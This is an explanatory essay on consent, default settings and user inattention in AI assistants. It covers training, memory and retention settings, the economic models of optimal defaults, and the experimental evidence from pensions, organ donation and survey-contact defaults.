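# Consent and defaults in AI assistants when users have little attention to spare

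## What assistants ask users to decide

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language and increasingly acts for its user by searching the web, sending email or buying things. Much of this requires personal information. The company behind the assistant must decide what it may do with that information and which actions the assistant may take alone, and it passes many of these decisions to the user. It usually does so by asking for consent, an agreement that makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong or illegal. Consent works best when people look at what they are agreeing to. Most users have little time for that, so it is unclear how much their agreement is worth, what the assistant should do when they haven't really chosen, and whether leaving a setting unchanged shows what they want.

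### The decisions

Suppose Ana, a school secretary, installs an assistant one evening for help with a letter to her landlord. She may face some of the decisions below before she gets to the letter, while others are in menus she may never open.

| Decision | What Ana gains by saying yes | What she would have to know to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Training: may the company use her chats to improve later models? | Perhaps a slightly better assistant, later, for everyone | Whether staff read the chats, how well the company strips out names, whether a later model could repeat something she typed, whether she can take anything back |
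| Retention: how long may the company keep her chats? | A history she can search | Who can open the stored chats, how good the security is, when a court or government can demand them |
| Memory: may the assistant keep information about her from one conversation and use it in later ones? | She need not repeat herself | What it has noted or inferred, when it will bring this up, who else might see it on her screen |
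| Personalised advertising | A free or cheaper service | What the company infers from her chats, who receives the inferences, whether advertising affects the answers |
| Connected accounts, such as email and calendar | The assistant can find her booking by itself | How much of the mailbox it reads and copies, and whether text in a stranger's email could steer it |
| Approval of actions | Errands done for her | What the action will do, whether she can undo it, how often the assistant gets this sort of thing wrong |

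Ana can fill in some of the last row herself. If the assistant asks to buy a train ticket, she knows where she is going and can check the date. The training row is harder, because no settings screen gives the answers. In *Murky Consent*, a law-review article, Solove (2024) admits that after more than twenty-five years of studying privacy, he still cannot decide with confidence whether to use a smart doorbell or a home assistant device. Properly assessing one company would take a long talk with its privacy officer and a review of its data-transfer contracts, its algorithms, and the data that trained them. Part of the answer would still be unknown, because the harm depends on what somebody later combines the data with.

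### Defaults and preferences

Ana wants her letter, so she leaves most of this alone and the defaults apply. A default is what happens if the user makes no choice. A practice is opt-in if it starts only when the user agrees, and opt-out if it runs until the user refuses. A pre-ticked box is therefore an opt-out. An active choice has no default, so the user must pick an option before continuing. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one action before an AI agent takes it. It works like an opt-in for that action, since nothing happens if Ana ignores it.

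Ana's "preference" can mean three things. Her revealed preference is what an observer infers from her actions, such as clicking, rating an answer or leaving a setting as it is. Her stated preference is what she reports when asked. Her reflective preference is what she would want after adequate information and thought. Ana might leave training on, say in a survey that she dislikes it, and conclude after an hour with an expert that she doesn't mind training but wants her chats deleted after a month. A large part of the difficulty is that nobody observes her reflective preference directly.

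### When consent is valid

Most of the thinking about valid consent comes from medicine, where the question is when a doctor may operate or a researcher may enrol a patient in a trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when a person capable of deciding gives it voluntarily and with enough information, which the doctor must disclose and the patient must understand. The conditions for personal data are similar. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary *Consent under GDPR* (2026), consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

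"Freely given" means the person has a real alternative. The EDPB's example is a photo-editing app that asks for location tracking and consent to behavioural advertising. Editing photos requires neither, so the app must still work for people who refuse. "Specific" means a separate consent for each purpose, and "improving the user experience" is too vague to count as a purpose. "Unambiguous" means a clear affirmative act, which rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, so a company without valid consent may still try to rely on another.

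Under the notice-and-consent model, a company describes a practice and the user's agreement makes it permissible. American law relies more on a version that Solove calls notice and choice, in which continuing to use the service or failing to opt out often counts as agreement. Ana's untouched training setting could therefore count as consent in the United States, but not in Europe. Solove thinks inaction signifies nothing, but he has little more faith in the European approach, since a person who clicks "accept" may understand no more than a person who did nothing.

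These conditions require very different amounts of Ana's attention. Disclosure requires none, since a company can publish an excellent explanation that nobody opens. An affirmative act takes a click, and Ana can click while thinking about her landlord. Voluntariness and a real alternative depend mostly on whether the company threatens her or makes refusal burdensome. But attention still matters, because a refusal button four menus deep is an alternative only for people who look for it, and a manipulative screen is more likely to work on someone in a hurry. Understanding depends almost entirely on attention, and a regulator will find it the hardest condition to check from outside.

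Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand for her consent to be valid. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything that the other side should disclose. Others hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. If a doctor offers a simple explanation and the patient makes no effort to follow it, it is hard to blame the doctor for the result. Those who think consent requires actual understanding reply that a researcher who sees that a volunteer has missed a serious risk has a reason to explain again, however good the first explanation was. A company that sees its users accept a long notice in two seconds is in much the same position as that researcher.

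The opportunity view also fits a single patient hearing a single explanation better than it fits a person who receives many requests. Ana could understand any one request if she tried, but she has no real opportunity to understand all the requests that reach her from every app and website in a year.

How much consent is needed also varies with the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts surgery with a routine blood draw, where a busy nurse need not explain remote risks. The standard is higher when the risk is greater, the matter is more private, or the person asking is more conflicted and less supervised. That last factor supports a stricter standard for a company that profits when Ana agrees. The case for asking is weaker in research on anonymised health records. The main danger there is a security breach, which few patients can assess, so asking them may protect them poorly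 and expert oversight may do more. Training on user data and retaining it look much like this research. Solove would give most privacy consent an intermediate status, as a weak licence that regulators can overturn. The company would still have duties, including loyalty to the user and avoiding unreasonable risk.

### Attention as a budget

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the theory that economists have built on this idea. In this theory, people cannot process all the information available to them but can choose what to look at. They weigh how much they expect looking to improve their decision against the mental effort it takes. So they look harder when more is at stake, when they are less sure of the answer, and when looking takes less effort. If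 looking takes enough effort, or if they already feel sure enough, they may not look at all and will do the same thing whatever the facts are.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Ana has thirty settings across her apps, each takes twenty minutes to understand, and a wrong setting causes an annoyance she would spend five minutes to avoid. Reading about all of them would take ten hours and save her at most two and a half, so she is right to read nothing. Yet she may have a dozen settings she would reject if she understood them. Telling her to read more would make her worse off, but better defaults or a quicker way to learn what the settings do would help.

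The numbers make Ana's situation look better than it is, because she has to guess what a setting is worth before she looks at it. If she wrongly assumes that any company with a privacy policy keeps everything confidential, she will see no reason to check and won't discover her mistake. Assessing each setting separately can also miss harms that add up. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues for assessing the harms and benefits of privacy choices cumulatively. A question about nausea, a connected calendar and an advertising profile may each reveal little about Ana, but together they may reveal that she is pregnant.

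Inattention is not always a sensible way to save time. Ana would ignore some of what she ignores now even if she had time to spare. Companies tend to ask for consent when people are eager to get on with something else, and the benefit of agreeing is immediate while the downsides are vague and distant. Solove adds that people tend to be optimistic about such downsides.

Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that consent moves the work of deciding from firms to individuals, who must gather the information, make the decision, and bear the liability if it turns out badly. Corren wants regulators to count this burden when they write rules, as they already count the cost of rules to firms. Even well-meant protections can add to this burden. The European requirement of separate consent for each purpose gives Ana finer control, but it also means more requests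 that take up her limited attention.

Ana might prefer to hand the decision over. Similarly, a patient may ask the doctor to skip the details and decide for her unless she says otherwise. This seems fairly compatible with the patient's autonomy because she can take the request back at any time. Bioethicists are warier of blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best. Telling an assistant to "just use sensible settings" could be either, depending on how easily Ana can find out what it did and reverse it.

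### Validity, defaults and wishes

Suppose the training setting was on when Ana installed the assistant and is still on a year later. Did she consent? Is "on" the right default? Does she want it on? People arguing about technology products often confuse these questions, though the answers can differ.

Whether Ana consented depends on what the company told her, what she understood, and whether she could refuse. The best default depends on how well each setting would serve everyone who will never open the menu. A default can be right without anybody's consent. Someone who defends opt-out organ donation, for example, can argue that the benefit to recipients outweighs the much smaller harm to the deceased, without claiming that the dead agreed to it. Ana might also give fully valid consent to a practice that would be a terrible default for other people.

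The phrase "presumed consent" blurs this distinction because it can mean either that Ana presumably agreed silently, which is usually false, or that she presumably would have agreed if asked. The second may well be true, and it is a reason to choose one default over another, but it is a prediction about what she would prefer on reflection, and she has still not consented.

Ana's behaviour may not show what she wants. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from the person's actual interests, and name five things that make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing and choices whose effects come at different times. Ana's settings page could involve all five. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, similarly argues that ordinary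 data on choices mix up what people want with what they perceive. If Ana never noticed the setting, its position is almost no evidence of her wishes. Solove warns against reading silence as indifference, since people often put off thinking about things they care about deeply. Reading Ana's silence as a suppressed objection would be just as rash, because she might look into training and find that she is happy to help.

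### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show which default serves inattentive people best, given assumptions about how much a wrong setting harms them and how much effort it takes to check, but it cannot supply those amounts. Controlled experiments, which randomly assign people to different defaults or notices, can show how a design changes what people do, but not, by themselves, which group got what it wanted. Surveys collect stated preferences, sometimes about practices that respondents have never thought about, and respondents lose nothing by exaggerating. An audit records a product's behavior or settings on a given date but doesn't study its users. Usage data cover very many people in real conditions but record revealed preferences, which have the problems just described. Trials of new designs come closest to answering the practical question of what to build, though only for the people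 and period they cover.

None of these directly measures reflective preference. Beshears and colleagues list indirect ways to infer it, including making people choose actively, seeing what they settle on after long experience, asking them, and looking at what well-informed people choose. For example, under the last method, if a data-protection officer uses the same assistant as Ana and cares about roughly the same things, the officer's settings might be a better guide to Ana's interests than her own.

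## Theory: which default serves people who do not look

Ana may leave her settings alone because deciding would take real time or effort, such as twenty minutes of her evening. Alternatively, deciding might take almost no effort, but she never noticed the setting or keeps putting it off. Economists who study defaults have found that the best policy can depend on which explanation is right, and that her behaviour may be identical under both.

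### As-if costs

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, put both explanations into one model. Write u for how good an option is for a person, d for the default, and b for the option that is best for her. She leaves the default only if

u(b) − u(d) > g

Here g, the as-if cost, is what switching away from the default would have to cost Ana to explain her behaviour, whether or not she would really bear that cost. If turning memory off would be worth 10 to her and she leaves it on, she is acting as if turning it off cost her at least 10.

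The next step is to work out how well off people end up. Someone who stays with the default gets u(d). Someone who leaves gets

u(b) − p × g

where p, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the as-if cost that is real. If Ana correctly judges that understanding the setting would take more effort than it is worth, p is 1. If she thinks it would take half an hour and it would really take ten minutes, p is about a third. If she never noticed the setting, or clings to whatever is already in place, p is 0, because switching would have cost her nothing that matters.

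An analyst can estimate u and g from data on choices by giving different people different defaults, recording what people who leave the default pick, and counting how many stay when the default is further from what people tend to want. This requires some assumption about the people who stay, for example that their tastes resemble those of the people who leave. But p doesn't appear in the first formula, so two groups with the same u and g would make the same choices even if p were 0 in one and 1 in the other. Collecting more data on choices therefore won't help estimate p.

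Unfortunately, p matters a great deal for policy. An active choice gives everyone her best option and makes everyone pay p × g. If p is 0, this is ideal. If p is 1, the people who would have stayed with a default were right to stay, since they had less to gain from switching than it would have cost them. Goldin and Reck prove that active choice is the best policy when p is low enough and the worst when p is high enough. (The exception is when everybody wants the same option, which should then simply be the default.)

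When p is high, it is often better to choose the default that the fewest people leave, a rule of thumb that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2003. Goldin and Reck show that this rule is optimal if three further conditions hold: how hard it is to leave the default is unrelated to what people want, a setting above someone's ideal hurts as much as one equally far below it, and people's ideals are distributed symmetrically around a single peak. The second condition is doubtful for privacy settings, where too little protection may hurt much more than too much.

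### A hundred users and a memory setting

Suppose an assistant has 100 users. Compared with having memory off, having it on would make 60 of them better off by 5 each, because they no longer have to repeat themselves. It would make the other 40 worse off by 10 each, perhaps because they share a screen with someone. Everyone's as-if cost is 12.

Nobody leaves either default, because the gain from switching is always less than the cost of 12. If memory starts on, each of the 40 would gain 10 by turning it off. If it starts off, each of the 60 would gain 5 by turning it on. With an active choice, the 60 pick "on" and gain 300 in total, the 40 pick "off", and all 100 incur the real part of the cost.

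| Policy | Total benefit | If p = 0 | If p = 0.25 | If p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on by default | (60 × 5) − (40 × 10) | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Memory off by default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active choice | 300 − 1200p | 300 | 0 | −900 |

So active choice is better only if p is below 0.25. Giving everyone the right setting is worth 3 per person more than leaving memory off for everyone, so asking is worthwhile only if the actual burden of answering averages less than 3 per person.

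Memory "on" is the worse default even though most users want it, because the minority loses more than the majority gains. A company that surveyed its users and went with the majority would therefore choose the wrong default. Its usage data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every user would keep whichever setting the company launched with.

Choosing the default that the fewest people leave also doesn't help here, because nobody leaves either default. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) point out in *Optimal Default Options* that when almost nobody opts out, a designer should consider the default's average effect on the whole population, which may not favor the default with the fewest opt-outs.

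The answer also changes if switching gets easier. Suppose the company moves the memory switch to the front page and the as-if cost falls to 8. If memory starts on, the 40 now turn it off. If it starts off, the 60 still don't turn it on. "On" now yields 300 − 320p, which beats "off" for any p below about 0.94, even though 40 people leave "on" and nobody leaves "off". If the cost falls to 4, everyone switches away from a default they dislike. "On" then yields 300 − 160p and "off" yields 300 − 240p, so the majority's preference is the better default because fewer people have to switch.

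This last case is an instance of a more general result from Bernheim and Mueller Gastell. They show that when there are only a few options and opting out takes little effort compared with what is at stake, the best default is the one that the fewest people opt out of, with more weight on the people who find opting out hardest. This holds however much people exaggerate the effort of opting out. Many of an assistant's settings are on/off switches, so the result is useful, but only for switches that users can find and will bother to use.

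### How much of the cost is real

Goldin and Reck apply their model to a 401(k), an American workplace pension, at a firm that matched half of what employees put in, up to 6% of salary. They estimate that employees behaved as if leaving the default cost $2,028 on average, for someone on the median salary of $40,000. If less than about 8% of this, or $162, is a real cost to employees, the best policy is active choice, which requires them to choose for themselves. Otherwise the best policy is a default contribution of 6%, which is also the default that the fewest employees leave. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that the best default barely changed between rival explanations of why people stay with it. Goldin and Reck agree when the employer can only choose among ordinary defaults, but not when it can also require an active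 choice.

At $19 an hour, the median wage in the data, choosing a contribution rate would have to take more than eight hours to cost $162. Goldin and Reck think this is implausibly long, which favours active choice. But they also show that active choice is the riskier policy. Compared with an ideal in which everyone gets their preferred rate without effort, the 6% default loses between 0.4% and 0.5% of salary whatever p is, while active choice loses between nothing and 4.4%. Someone who thought every value of p equally likely would expect to lose 0.4% with the default and 2.3% with active choice. The difference arises because only people who leave a default have to decide, and they mostly find leaving easy, whereas active choice also requires a decision from the people who find deciding hardest.

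The pension threshold shouldn't be applied to assistants. A poor contribution rate can cost an employee a lot of money over a career, so the form is worth an hour of their time. A poor memory setting may only be annoying, in which case even a few minutes could be too much. But the method carries over fairly well. Goldin and Reck suggest pricing the time a decision takes, or looking at what people pay to avoid similar chores, such as tax preparers' fees. A company could time users as they read about memory and choose a setting.

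These calculations assume that people who choose actively choose well. Suppose instead that a fraction e of each group in the memory example picks the wrong option. Active choice then yields 300 − 700e, so even if deciding takes no effort, it does worse than "off" once more than 43% of people get it wrong. People clicking at random would get it wrong half the time. Goldin and Reck similarly find that if employees choosing their own pension contributions save about 7% too little on average, active choice can't be the best policy even when p is 0.

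The time people spend on a choice also affects how often they get it wrong. If a screen forces Ana to choose before she can write to her landlord, she can click something in two seconds, but she is unlikely to have thought about it. If she reads the explanation first, she will make fewer mistakes, but the reading may take more effort than the right setting is worth. An active choice works well when people can answer the question correctly without much reading.

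### When learning is dear and clicking is cheap

The as-if cost lumps together the effort of switching and the effort of working out whether to switch. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that the two should be kept apart, as a mechanical cost, which is the effort of switching, and an information cost, which is the time and effort needed to learn which option is better for oneself. For a connected calendar, the mechanical cost is a click on "Allow", while the information cost includes finding out what the assistant reads, what it copies and who could misuse the data.

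Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that the effort of learning about a setting doesn't necessarily keep people at the default, because people often change settings they don't understand. Ana has two decisions to make, whether to learn what a setting does and whether to switch it. If learning takes too much effort but switching is easy, she can still switch on a guess.

Their argument also holds for the hundred users. Suppose that a click reduces a user's payoff by 0.5, and that finding out whether she is one of the 60 or one of the 40 takes too much effort for anyone to bother. If users know the proportions, each can work out that memory is worth −1 to her on average. They will leave memory off if it starts off and turn it off if it starts on, so the group avoids the worse outcome without anyone learning about her own case.

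Now suppose that everyone believes that 80 of the 100 benefit from memory, perhaps because the company advertises it well. Each user expects to gain 2 from it, so if memory is off by default, all of them turn it on. Together they lose 100 from memory and another 50 from clicking. They would have been better off if the company had turned memory on for them. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call a default "slippery" when people leave it easily and without good information, as all 100 users do here.

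Overdrafts may be a real example. In 2010 the US Federal Reserve ruled that banks could charge overdraft fees on debit-card purchases only if customers agreed to the service. The rule was meant to protect people who often overdrew their accounts, but 45% of them opted in anyway. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think most of these decisions were uninformed. The 45% figure alone doesn't establish this, since a customer who is often short of money might have good reason to want her card to keep working.

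If learning takes too much effort and people's beliefs are wrong, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar recommend setting the default that people believe is best, because people would only have to click to undo a protective one. This seems too pessimistic when some people never touch their settings, since a protective default still helps them. In the memory example, a user who never touches the setting is better off by 1 on average if memory is off by default, while a user who mistakenly turns it on anyway loses only 0.5, the effort of clicking. So if more than a third of users never touch the setting, "off" is still the better default.

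The default can also affect whether people bother to learn. In Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's numerical example, with accurate beliefs, finding out which option suits you is worth 6.6 under the default that is worse on average and 5.4 under the better one. Under the worse default, even an ignorant person would pay to switch, and learning may save her from switching needlessly. A regulator could therefore choose an unattractive default to get people to read, but in this example the extra reading is worth having only when learning costs between 5.4 and 5.6. Below 5.4, people read under either default. Between 5.6 and 6.6, the unattractive default makes them read more than is worthwhile, and above 6.6 it makes them switch without reading.

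Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's results, including the one about on/off switches, rest on the assumption that carrying out a choice takes effort, and they leave out the effort people need to understand what they want. Their advice therefore applies better to whether Ana wants dark mode than to whether she wants her chats used for training.

### Putting it off

Ana may also know that she wants memory off and intend to change it tomorrow. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models this kind of delay for pensions, after finding that more new employees enrolled when a firm required them to state a choice. In each period, a person learns how much effort it would take to switch that day. If she switches, she makes that effort only once. If she waits, she suffers a small loss from having the wrong setting and faces the decision again next period.

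Some waiting is sensible, since next week may be less busy. But Carroll and colleagues also assume present bias, meaning people give today's effort its full weight and multiply all later costs and benefits by a factor β. If β is 0.7, a future benefit of 10 counts as 7 today. People then wait longer than they would advise themselves to.

With moderate present bias, the people who lose most from a default can be those who dislike it moderately, rather than those who dislike it most. People who strongly dislike it switch at once, and people who slightly dislike it lose little by staying. Those in between keep putting off the switch, and their losses add up over the years. They would be better off with a default they disliked enough to switch immediately.

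Which policy is best then depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their ideals differ. Take the question of how long a company should keep Ana's chats:

- If people procrastinate little and want similar periods, the best default is in the middle of the range.
- If they procrastinate a lot and want very different periods, the company should make them choose.
- For some cases in between, the best default is towards one end of the range, so that people at the other end find it bad enough to leave immediately.

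Procrastination alone is a weaker argument for active choice than it might seem. Goldin and Reck show that for people who foresee their own procrastination, p equals β. With β at 0.7, the real cost in the memory example would be 8.4 per person, far more than the 3 that a correct choice is worth. But someone who always believes she will do it tomorrow never switches, so her as-if cost looks enormous, and almost none of it is real. The decision would still take her the same twenty minutes, which is a good reason to ask what a decision really costs in time and effort, p × g, rather than what share of the as-if cost is real.

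Carroll and colleagues add that defaults work better when the planner knows more than individuals do. They would make employees choose how much to save, since this depends on private circumstances such as children and a spouse's savings, but would set a default for how to invest the money, because many people know little about investing. By the same reasoning, an assistant might ask Ana about memory after a few weeks, when she knows whether repeating herself annoys her. It would have less reason to ask her to judge how well the company removes names from training data. But a planner who knows more than Ana still has to choose the default with her interests in mind.

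### When a person's choices conflict

Goldin and Reck assume that p has a true value, even if nobody can observe it. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell are less sure. If Ana forms her views on memory only when somebody asks, and those views depend on how they ask, she may have no true preference.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way of judging welfare that doesn't require true preferences. Roughly, one option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This criterion never overrules her choices, but it sometimes gives no answer, as in the memory example. With an as-if cost of 12, every user keeps memory on when it starts on and keeps it off when it starts off, so neither option counts as better for anyone. Asking everyone for an active choice wouldn't settle which is better, because the earlier choices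 would still count.

The criterion is more informative when some people switch. With a cost of 8, the 40 users who dislike memory end up with it off under either default, so "off" is better for them. The other 60 still keep whichever setting they start with, so the criterion doesn't determine which is better for them. This seems a roughly accurate summary of what their behaviour reveals, but the company still has to pick a default.

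One approach is to count only some choices, for example by ignoring those of people who didn't know the setting existed. This is reasonable, but someone must then decide which choices were mistakes, which is the judgement about p in another form. Another approach is to calculate welfare twice, once respecting people's reluctance to switch and once treating it as a bias, and to check whether the same policy is best both times. Bernheim and colleagues found that one default was best both times for the pensions they studied. In the memory example, however, active choice is 900 worse than leaving memory off if all of the as-if cost counts, and 300 better if none of it does.

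### When the company profits from the default

So far, the party choosing the default has wanted what is best for users. Suppose instead that the company earns a little from each user who has memory on, and cares only about that income. It will turn memory on by default. With an as-if cost of 12, nobody will leave the default, and users will lose 100 in total even if the company gains only a penny from each. In this case, g in Goldin and Reck's first formula is how much worse than Ana's best option the company can make the default before she leaves it.

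The company also has a reason to change g. It can raise the mechanical cost of leaving a default it likes by hiding the switch or adding steps. If the law imposes a protective default, the company will instead want a large button that lets people leave in one click. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar note that companies can also raise information costs, with half-truths or by burying the important facts in detail. A regulator who counts only clicks would miss these tactics, and might even approve of the large button.

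There is usually a limit to how far such a company will go. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell study a designer who wants people to have more of something than they want for themselves, such as an employer who thinks workers save too little. If people's ideals follow a bell curve and opting out is easy, this designer's best default lies between the 50th and 84th percentiles of those ideals, because too many people would opt out of a more extreme one. A company that wanted to keep chats for longer than its users would like might likewise choose a period that is fairly long but not unusual. The limit disappears if opting out is so hard that nobody does it, or if many users already want the maximum.

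Ana may also read the default as advice. This is sensible if whoever set it knows more than she does and is on her side. If she knows that the company's interests differ from hers, she can ignore the advice, and Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think that little harm is done. But she may trust a company she shouldn't and keep a bad default that she would otherwise have changed. In laboratory experiments, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) found that people were more willing to accept a default when the default-setter's interests were closer to their own. But people were also more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice, which suggests that defaults influence people beyond the information they carry.

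A conflict of interest strengthens the case for active choice, since the company can no longer profit from people who do nothing. But the company still writes the question, and if it describes memory so attractively that all 100 users click "yes", their total loss is the same 100 as when memory was on by default, plus whatever effort it took to answer.

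## Experiments on defaults: savings, organ donation and privacy

The models in the last section assume that many people keep whatever setting they start with. The best-known evidence for this comes from pensions and organ donation. In a smaller set of experiments, researchers asked people for permission to contact them again, which is closer to what an assistant does.

### Automatic enrolment in pensions

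Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health-care and insurance company with a 401(k) plan. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or make a phone call. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund, and let them change the rate or leave at any time. They compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, once both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Of those hired after the change, 86% were saving in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired before.

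The company didn't assign people to the groups at random, though the groups were similar in most respects. The comparison also slightly overstates the effect of automatic enrolment, because the company had lifted its one-year wait to join for the earlier group only three months before the measurement. But even a year later, only 49% of that group had joined.

The default affected how much people saved as well as whether they saved. About three-quarters of savers in the automatic group contributed exactly 3% of pay, compared with roughly a tenth of savers hired earlier. Some of the automatic group's 3% savers would have saved nothing without the default, but Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. The average contribution among savers fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%.

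These figures imply that average saving, including people who saved nothing, was about 2.7% of pay before the change and 3.8% after it. Participation therefore rose by 49 percentage points, while saving rose by about one. A year later, the earlier group's saving had risen to roughly 3.5% of pay, partly because the company had begun to match its contributions. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from the published version of Madrian and Shea's paper that, according to their simulations, automatic enrolment might even reduce total savings after a few years.

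### Savings in the long run

Later work suggests that automatic enrolment raises savings only a little. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed about 118,000 employees at nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. For each employee, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the balance left in the plan after withdrawals. They estimated that the policies raised saving by 0.6% of income on average, and the estimate was the same at the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone. If they had used only the first year's contributions and assumed that most people accept the yearly increases, as early studies did, their average estimate across all nine firms would have been 2.6%.

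Much of the initial gain disappears because people who start outside the plan join later or raise their contributions faster. Employees also change jobs often, sometimes before they have a right to all of the employer's matching money, and when they leave they withdraw 42% of their account balances. Employees are less likely to accept the automatic increases than to stay enrolled. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third.

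Nine firms is a small sample, and the estimate assumes that people who leave join a similar plan and behave the same way there. Still, only a large error would bring the figure back to 2.6%. When Choi and colleagues substituted the higher acceptance rates for automatic increases that the investment firm Vanguard reports, the estimate rose by only 0.4% of income at the firms that used automatic increases.

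The ability to catch up on saving later also affects estimates of how strongly people are attached to a default. Goldin and Reck estimated that employees behaved as if leaving the pension default cost them about $2,000. Choukhmane puts the figure at around $250, because someone who isn't saving this year can save more in later years. Staying out of the plan for a while therefore loses employees less money than it appears to, so a smaller cost is enough to explain why they do it.

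### Organ donation

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. 82% chose to be donors when the default was to donate, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate. With no default, 79% chose to be donors, which suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the default of not donating kept many of them from choosing to.

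In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans, after publishing their analysis plan. They found the same pattern. 73.5% chose to be donors when donating was the default, 62.5% when not donating was the default, and 69.7% when there was no default. The default effect therefore seems to be real, but the difference between the two defaults was only 11 percentage points, compared with 40 in the original experiment.

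Real countries differ far more than this. In countries where people must opt in, the share recorded as willing to donate is often in the tens of per cent, while in opt-out countries it can be in the high nineties. But the opt-in figure includes only people who signed up, while the opt-out figure includes everyone who didn't object, even those who have never thought about it.

It is much less clear whether presumed consent leads to more transplants. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite figures showing that donation rates are higher on average in opt-out countries. But these countries may differ from others in how they run their hospitals, how many people die in circumstances that allow donation, and how they approach families. Comparing one country before and after a change avoids some of these problems. Wales adopted an opt-out system in 2015, and *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín,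 2021) cites a 2018 study by Parsons as evidence that the new default did not increase donation. With only two or three years of data from a small country, a modest increase could have gone unnoticed.

Defaults probably affect transplants less than they affect the register, because few people die in a way that makes donation possible and doctors in many countries ask the family before going ahead. Relatives who know only that the dead person never opted out have very little evidence of what that person wanted, and may be more inclined to refuse than if the person had signed up.

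### Permission to get in touch

Ana's settings have more in common with a question in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002). At the end of a health survey, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked members of an online panel for permission to contact them about more such surveys. Of those who saw an empty box marked "Notify me about more health surveys", 48% ticked it. Of those whose empty box was marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", 96% left it empty and so agreed to be contacted.

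This comparison overstates the effect of the default because it changes the wording at the same time. Johnson and colleagues also tested both boxes pre-ticked. When "Notify me" was pre-ticked, 74% agreed, so changing only the default raised agreement by 26 points, about half of the full difference.

In a second experiment, 235 people chose between "Yes" and "No", with "Yes", "No" or neither selected in advance. Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated this experiment and got very different results. The table shows how many people agreed to further contact.

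| Wording | Answer selected in advance | 2002 experiment | 2023 replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | Refuse | 60% | 89% |
| "Notify me" | Neither | 89% | 93% |
| "Notify me" | Agree | 89% | 93% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Refuse | 44% | 34% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Neither | 71% | 25% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Agree | 77% | 28% |

In 2002 the default made a difference of about 30 points with either wording. In 2023 it made almost no difference overall, while the wording made one of more than 60 points. The original experiment had only about 39 people per version, so its result may have been partly luck. Attitudes to online surveys may also have changed in twenty years, and the people in the replication took surveys for money, so many of them probably wanted more surveys.

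The wording result probably reflects careless reading. The screen asked people whether they would be interested in hearing about other surveys, then showed "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" with the options "Yes" and "No". About 71% clicked "Yes", which meant refusing. They are unlikely to have all meant to refuse, since 92% of the people who saw the positive wording wanted to be notified. Many probably answered the question above and missed the "NOT".

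Another part of the replication fits this explanation. Chandrashekar and colleagues offered some participants information about organ donation, which most of them seem not to have wanted. Here the majority clicked "No" under both wordings, so the negative wording produced more agreement instead of less. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the default mattered in this part. Its abstract reports no effect, while its results give 50% agreement with opt-out and 37% with opt-in.)

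None of these people was deciding whether to share sensitive data. An unwanted survey invitation is a small nuisance, and people might read more carefully if asked about their medical records, though privacy settings are also harder to understand. Some evidence from real products suggests that people seldom return to these decisions. Kormylo and Adjerid, in *Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, cite research on AdChoices, a scheme that lets Americans opt out of advertising based on their online behaviour. People had used it in only 0.23% of cases where an advert appeared. They may not mind such advertising, or they may never have heard of AdChoices.

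### Why people keep the default

Psychologists and economists usually offer three explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is effort, which includes working out what to choose as well as making the change. The second is endorsement, meaning that people take the default as a recommendation. The third is that the default becomes a reference point, so people give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain.

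These explanations are difficult to separate in an ordinary workplace. An employee who stays at 3% might believe that it is a sensible amount, or might never have got round to thinking about it. Madrian and Shea thought that both inertia and endorsement contributed, since many employees seemed to treat the company's choice of fund as investment advice.

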